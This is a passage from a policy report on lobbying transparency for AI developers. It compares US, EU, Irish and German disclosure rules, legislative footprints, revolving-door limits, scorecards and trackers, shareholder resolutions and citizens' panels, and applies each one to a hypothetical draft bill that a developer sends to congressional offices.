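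Few countries require detailed disclosure of lobbying. Twenty-nine of the countries covered by the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) have a lobbying register, an official public record of who lobbies whom. Only 12 of them make lobbyists name the law or regulation they are trying to influence, and only seven require spending figures. On average, OECD members meet 43 percent of the organisation's criteria for lobbying rules and 38 percent of those for practice. Neither score measures whether disclosure leads to better laws.

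### The American register

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company must register with Congress if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and employs a lobbyist. The act defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying over three months. The company's quarterly reports list its lobbying spending, the subjects it lobbied on, its lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted.

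The reports are due about three weeks after the quarter ends. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* gave 21 April 2025 as the deadline for that year's first quarter. In the example, the developer would have until about 20 January, almost 16 weeks after it sent the draft. Readers would then learn that it had lobbied Congress on AI, but not which five offices received the draft or what it contained.

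Some people who influence officials never appear in the lobbying register. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives describes a law firm where one lawyer talks to officials for a client, but only 15 percent of her work for that client is lobbying. For a colleague the share is 25 percent, but he never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client. A large developer will have registered lobbyists anyway, but it can also send a scientist or executive who does too little lobbying to count as a lobbyist, and it doesn't have to list that person's name.

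The act leaves out both state lobbying and campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. Nvidia uses the tax-law definition, which includes both, so its totals cover kinds of spending that Anthropic's and OpenAI's omit.

The information companies do report seems fairly reliable. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked 101 quarterly lobbying reports. It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or spending for 94 percent of all such reports, and every listed lobbyist's activity for 80 percent. But the law doesn't require GAO to look for companies that failed to register or for lobbying that a report left out, so the audit doesn't measure how much lobbying goes unreported.

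GAO's figures don't show strict enforcement of the act, although one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named it as an example of effective, strictly enforced transparency. Federal prosecutors in Washington received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the reports in about 46 percent of these cases. Many of the open cases concern people who have since left the firm. The prosecutors say they have enough resources, though only one employee works on this full time.

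The filings are useful for measuring how fast lobbying is growing. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used them to calculate that lobbyist activity on AI had grown by 265 percent in three years. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the lobbyists, about 30 percent of the total. But the filings don't show how many of those lobbyists wanted stricter rules.

### What other countries disclose

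The European Union's three main institutions jointly run a Transparency Register of lobbyists. European commissioners and their senior staff may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and they publish those meetings, normally within two weeks. Corporate Europe Observatory could therefore count how many of the Commission's 2023 meetings on AI were with industry. But the register covers few national government officials, and national governments received the confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked to make the assessment of discrimination optional.

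Published diaries record only meetings, so they also miss letters, advertising and payments to other groups, as the OECD warns. If the developer in the example never met the five offices, a diary would show nothing. Canada has one of the OECD's highest scores for lobbying transparency, but its monthly reports on contacts with senior officials cover only conversations arranged in advance, so they would miss the e-mail too.

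Ireland's lobbying register shows that a register can record positions. Three times a year, lobbyists report which officials they contacted, what they contacted them about and what result they wanted. Several American developers have European offices in Dublin and already have to describe their aims this way when they lobby Irish officials. A company can still write something vague, such as "to support a balanced framework", and nobody can check the description without the underlying documents.

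Germany goes further by requiring lobbyists, since 2024, to upload their main position papers on federal legislation to the register. The company would probably have to upload a similar draft bill in Germany, unless it decided that the draft wasn't important enough to count as a main position paper or explained the wording in conversation instead of in writing.

### Legislative footprints

Unlike a register, which lists what lobbyists did, a legislative footprint starts from a particular law. The OECD wants governments to make footprints mandatory where possible. Its definition covers who tried to influence a decision, what they submitted and how officials sought a range of views. The OECD's *Lobbying in the 21st Century* describes footprints more ambitiously, as disclosures of how officials took lobbyists' contributions into account.

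In California, a footprint of the first kind would have shown who asked legislators to drop outside audits from SB 53, but only the second kind would have required the legislators to explain how they dealt with the request.

German ministries must now say in the notes to a bill which outside contributions substantially influenced it. Each ministry decides for itself which contributions qualify, and the rule is too new for anyone to know whether it changes laws. Even with better enforcement, legislative footprints like this one would miss some influence because they only accompany bills. They would reveal nothing if the five offices used the developer's arguments to block someone else's bill and never introduced one of their own.

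Freedom of information laws can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's paper on the EU's AI Act became public through one such law. The American law does not apply to Congress. But if the developer had sent its draft to the Commerce Department, anyone could have requested a copy, though the department could have withheld parts as confidential business information.

### The disclosure bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several AI disclosure bills in 2026, but published accounts of them mention no requirement that developers reveal what they ask of officials. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would make developers disclose their training data, computing power and testing. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. *Four Senators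 Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another Senate bill, which covers the financing of AI spending.

Senator Adam Schiff came closest to addressing influence. In July, Tani (2026) reported in *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* that a Schiff bill would require online influencers to disclose when a political committee had paid for a post. The bill would probably cover videos that Leading the Future's super PACs commission. By Tani's description, it would not cover posts that a developer or a nonprofit pays for, so a donor could avoid the label by paying through either.

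### Keeping officials independent

Disclosure doesn't help much if the officials who read a draft hope to work for the company that wrote it. Many countries therefore make former officials wait before they lobby their old colleagues. House guidance gives the example of a congressional chief of staff who joins a law firm, waits one year and then calls her former boss about a client's bill. The call is legal, and the register should show her old job. But GAO estimates that about 22 percent of quarterly reports may not properly disclose lobbyists' past government posts.

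Seventy percent of the countries in the OECD's data have waiting periods for officials, but only Estonia, France and Romania have them for lobbyists who move into government. France also reviews the new jobs of senior officials for three years after they leave office. This review evidently doesn't bar them all from lobbying, since Cédric O was leading Mistral's lobbying within two years of leaving government.

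One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict. Training would help. Longer bans are harder to justify, because governments also need people who have built frontier models, and some won't join if they can't return to industry afterward.

Governments with their own technical staff need to rely less on a developer's account. In the example, an aide could ask government scientists whether the tests in the draft would detect a dangerous model. Their answer would help the aide, but the public would learn it only if someone published it. Developers can limit such checks by refusing access to a model or hiring the scientists away. Wei and colleagues say government and civil society urgently need more expertise, but they present this as a preliminary suggestion and don't test it.

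Public money can also help poorer groups take part. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers and others in standard-setting. California's utilities regulator pays the costs of groups that contribute substantially to one of its decisions. An AI agency could do the same, for example by paying for an advocacy group to hire an engineer who can check a developer's cost estimates. The agency would need to know who else funds the group, because otherwise a company could set up its own group and have taxpayers pay for its lobbying.

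### Lessons from tobacco and medicines

The best-known rule on contact with an industry is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation and to make those meetings public. Birhane and colleagues draw on tobacco control when they call for more separation between AI companies and regulators, though they acknowledge that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

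Only part of the tobacco rule fits AI. Governments want people to stop smoking, so they lose little by limiting contact with cigarette companies. But they want people to be able to use AI safely, and they depend on developers for information about new models. AI regulators could still adopt the duty to make contacts public unchanged, because it makes sense whether or not a government opposes the product.

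Medicine provides better evidence on research funding. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device companies reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies. The same may be true of AI policy research, although nobody has shown it on that scale. Wei and colleagues recommend independent grants and access to computing power, so that academics don't need company money. Birhane and colleagues want researchers to declare conflicts of interest at conferences and in journals.

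Banning everyone with company ties would exclude many critics. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a small group of researchers who were very critical of corporate influence whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Disclosure is more practical than a ban. Birhane and colleagues name the five funders of the laboratory that led their study, while Wei and colleagues credit gifts from "RAND supporters" without naming these donors to their research institute. The OECD says research bodies that try to influence policy should disclose their larger sources of funding.

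### Where the proposed remedies conflict

The three main sets of proposals start from different views of the problem. Wei and colleagues focus on expertise and access, because officials who depend on companies for information will tend to see problems as the companies do. One expert told them that the stage before anyone drafts a bill may matter most, since it determines what the draft looks like. They propose bringing in other groups at that stage.

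Birhane and colleagues doubt that governments already close to the industry will adopt such safeguards. They put more weight on protests, lawsuits, investigative journalism and alliances with labour unions. They cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism shifts public opinion and moderate evidence that it influences how people vote and how politicians communicate. They also credit organisers with helping to change the US government's position in 2021 on patent rules for COVID-19 products.

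The Campaign Legal Center focuses mainly on elections. It wants to make donors easier to trace and to tighten the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates. It considers these steps insufficient and also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. That would take a new Supreme Court majority on the issue or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of 38 states.

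These proposals conflict in practice. Separating officials from industry makes it harder to hire the experts that Wei and colleagues want in government. Consulting more groups takes time, as they admit, and AI models change quickly. A cap on election spending would have restricted both Leading the Future and Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Building the movement that Birhane and colleagues describe may also require large donors, at least at first.

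Governments can expand their technical staff and publish lobbying documents before there is agreement on the other proposals. But most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough, and Transparency International's *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* stresses that governments must also make influence more equal. Publishing a register that shows a company meeting officials seven times as often as its critics does not, by itself, give the critics more meetings.

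### Scorecards and trackers

Campaigners and researchers can compare companies without waiting for a new law. The Good Lobby (2024), a European nonprofit, has a tracker that awards points for disclosing lobbying positions, among other criteria. The most developed model comes from climate policy, where InfluenceMap, a think tank in London, grades companies from A+ to F by comparing their lobbying with benchmarks based on climate science and the Paris Agreement. It also grades trade associations and counts their lobbying in member companies' scores, which makes it harder for a company to praise a rule in public while opposing it through an association.

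Investors use these grades. In 2019 Shell left an American refining association over differences on climate policy, after investors had pressed it to review its memberships. The grades were at most part of the reason, but the case shows that a company may leave an association when shareholders question its membership.

AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, so anyone who grades developers has to decide which policies are good. The Future of Life Institute faced this problem in July 2025, when it compared what seven developers had done on the EU's AI Act, state laws and preemption. The comparison was part of a wider index in which outside experts grade the companies on safety. The institute campaigns for strict AI rules, so a developer that opposes such rules might reasonably question its choice of topics.

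It reports where Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic stood on preemption, but for nine of the 21 entries the institute found no public information, including all six for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. Such an entry could mean that a company didn't lobby or that its lobbying went unnoticed, so a secretive company can look better than an open one.

Summaries can also blur a developer's position. According to the institute, OpenAI argued that the outside evaluations and incident reports in SB 1047 would hinder innovation. But OpenAI's letter to Scott Wiener mainly argued that the federal government, not California, should handle such risks. A scorecard could avoid some of these disputes by measuring consistency, for instance whether a developer's private requests match its public statements, though the scorers would need to see those requests.

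Tech Influence Watch, a reader-funded website run by the writer Molly White, tracks election spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups. White records whether the groups achieved their goal in each race. On election night in 2026, the site listed the groups' spending in earlier primaries for 88 seats. They had achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money had gone to the winning side. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only one might misjudge the groups' success.

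A tracker can show only what committees report. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the center filed in May 2026 against two of Leading the Future's super PACs, accusing them of using shell companies to conceal whom they were paying. The complaint alleges that each sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the allegation is true, the super PACs hid who made the advertisements even though they reported their payments.

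### Shareholders and citizens' panels

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions asking for a report on lobbying, including payments to trade associations. The votes are usually advisory, and at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders' special shares carry a majority of the votes. If founders hold 60 percent of the votes and oppose a resolution, it gets only 30 percent even when three-quarters of the other votes support it. Managers may still respond to such a result because it shows what most outside investors want.

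OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed their shares by September 2026, though the Campaign Legal Center reported that both were moving toward it. Until they list, only their existing investors can put this kind of pressure on them. After listing, the companies could copy the special shares that protect Meta's and Alphabet's founders.

A citizens' panel brings in people with no stake in the company. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent system since 2019, in which randomly chosen residents make recommendations and parliament must explain why it rejects any of them. A similar panel on AI could question a developer about its draft bill and require a written answer from the committee in charge. Panels usually take months and are fairly expensive, because organisers must recruit members, pay them and run several sessions. Whoever sets the question and chooses the expert witnesses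 can influence the result, and politicians can give a vague answer and still meet the duty to reply.

### What each mechanism would reveal about the draft

The table applies these mechanisms to the draft that the developer sent on 1 October. Foreign rules appear as if Congress had copied them.

| Mechanism | What it would reveal | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying report | That the developer lobbied Congress on AI, and its total spending | Everyone | About 20 January |
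| EU-style published meetings | Date and subject of any meeting, but not an e-mail | Everyone | Two weeks after the meeting |
| Irish-style register | The officials contacted and the result the developer wanted | Everyone | January |
| German-style upload | The text, if it counts as a main position paper | Everyone | Probably within months |
| Legislative footprint | Who submitted text for a bill | Everyone | When a bill appears, if one does |
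| Past-employment disclosure | Which of the lobbyists used to work in government | Everyone | With the first report that names them |
| Government technical staff | Whether the draft's tests would work | The offices that ask | Days or weeks |
| Scorecard | The developer's position, if it is already public | Readers | The next edition |
| Election tracker | Super PAC spending on the five members' races | Everyone | After the committees report it |
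| Shareholder resolution | General lobbying policy and spending | Investors, often the public | A year or more |
| Citizens' panel | The developer's reasons, if the panel gets the draft | Panel members, then everyone | Months |
| Leak | The full text | Everyone | Unpredictable |

A leak can reveal more than any American mechanism now in force, but it depends on luck and on someone being willing to break a confidence. According to CNA, Politico had three unnamed sources for its report on Anthropic's bill. A developer that shared its draft with two trusted offices instead of several might never have to defend the draft in public.

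### Costs and legal limits

In GAO's interviews with American lobbyists, 85 of 95 said that the quarterly reporting now required was very or somewhat easy. But these lobbyists already file reports, and having to record every contact would affect small groups much more. If each entry took 15 minutes, a charity with two employees and 400 contacts a year would spend 100 hours on this, or about two and a half working weeks. A developer with ten times as many contacts would need half of one employee's time.

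A spending threshold would exempt most small groups, as the $16,000 limit does now. It should not exempt a group that a large company pays to lobby, or companies would divide the work among several small groups. The OECD also suggests simpler forms that offer standard options and fill in details from existing databases.

Small groups also face risks that more money wouldn't remove, such as intimidation and abusive lawsuits. The OECD recommends protecting people who scrutinise lobbying from both. Such protection would be worth including in any American law, given that OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics, even though the company says it had legitimate reasons.

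The Constitution limits what Congress can make people disclose. Courts have accepted requirements that lobbyists register and report their spending, but a law that made them publish every text they send would go further than the one the Supreme Court upheld in 1954. Requiring groups to disclose their donors would be legally riskier still. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because it collected far more information than the state needed.

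Congress could avoid some of these problems by putting the duty on its own members. Each chamber sets its own rules, and either could require offices to publish any draft bill they receive from a registered lobbyist within, say, ten days. Lobbyists could still send what they liked, and small charities would have no forms to fill in. The draft from the example would be online by 11 October if the developer sent it in writing and the five offices obeyed the rule. The rule would not cover a draft read to them over the telephone.
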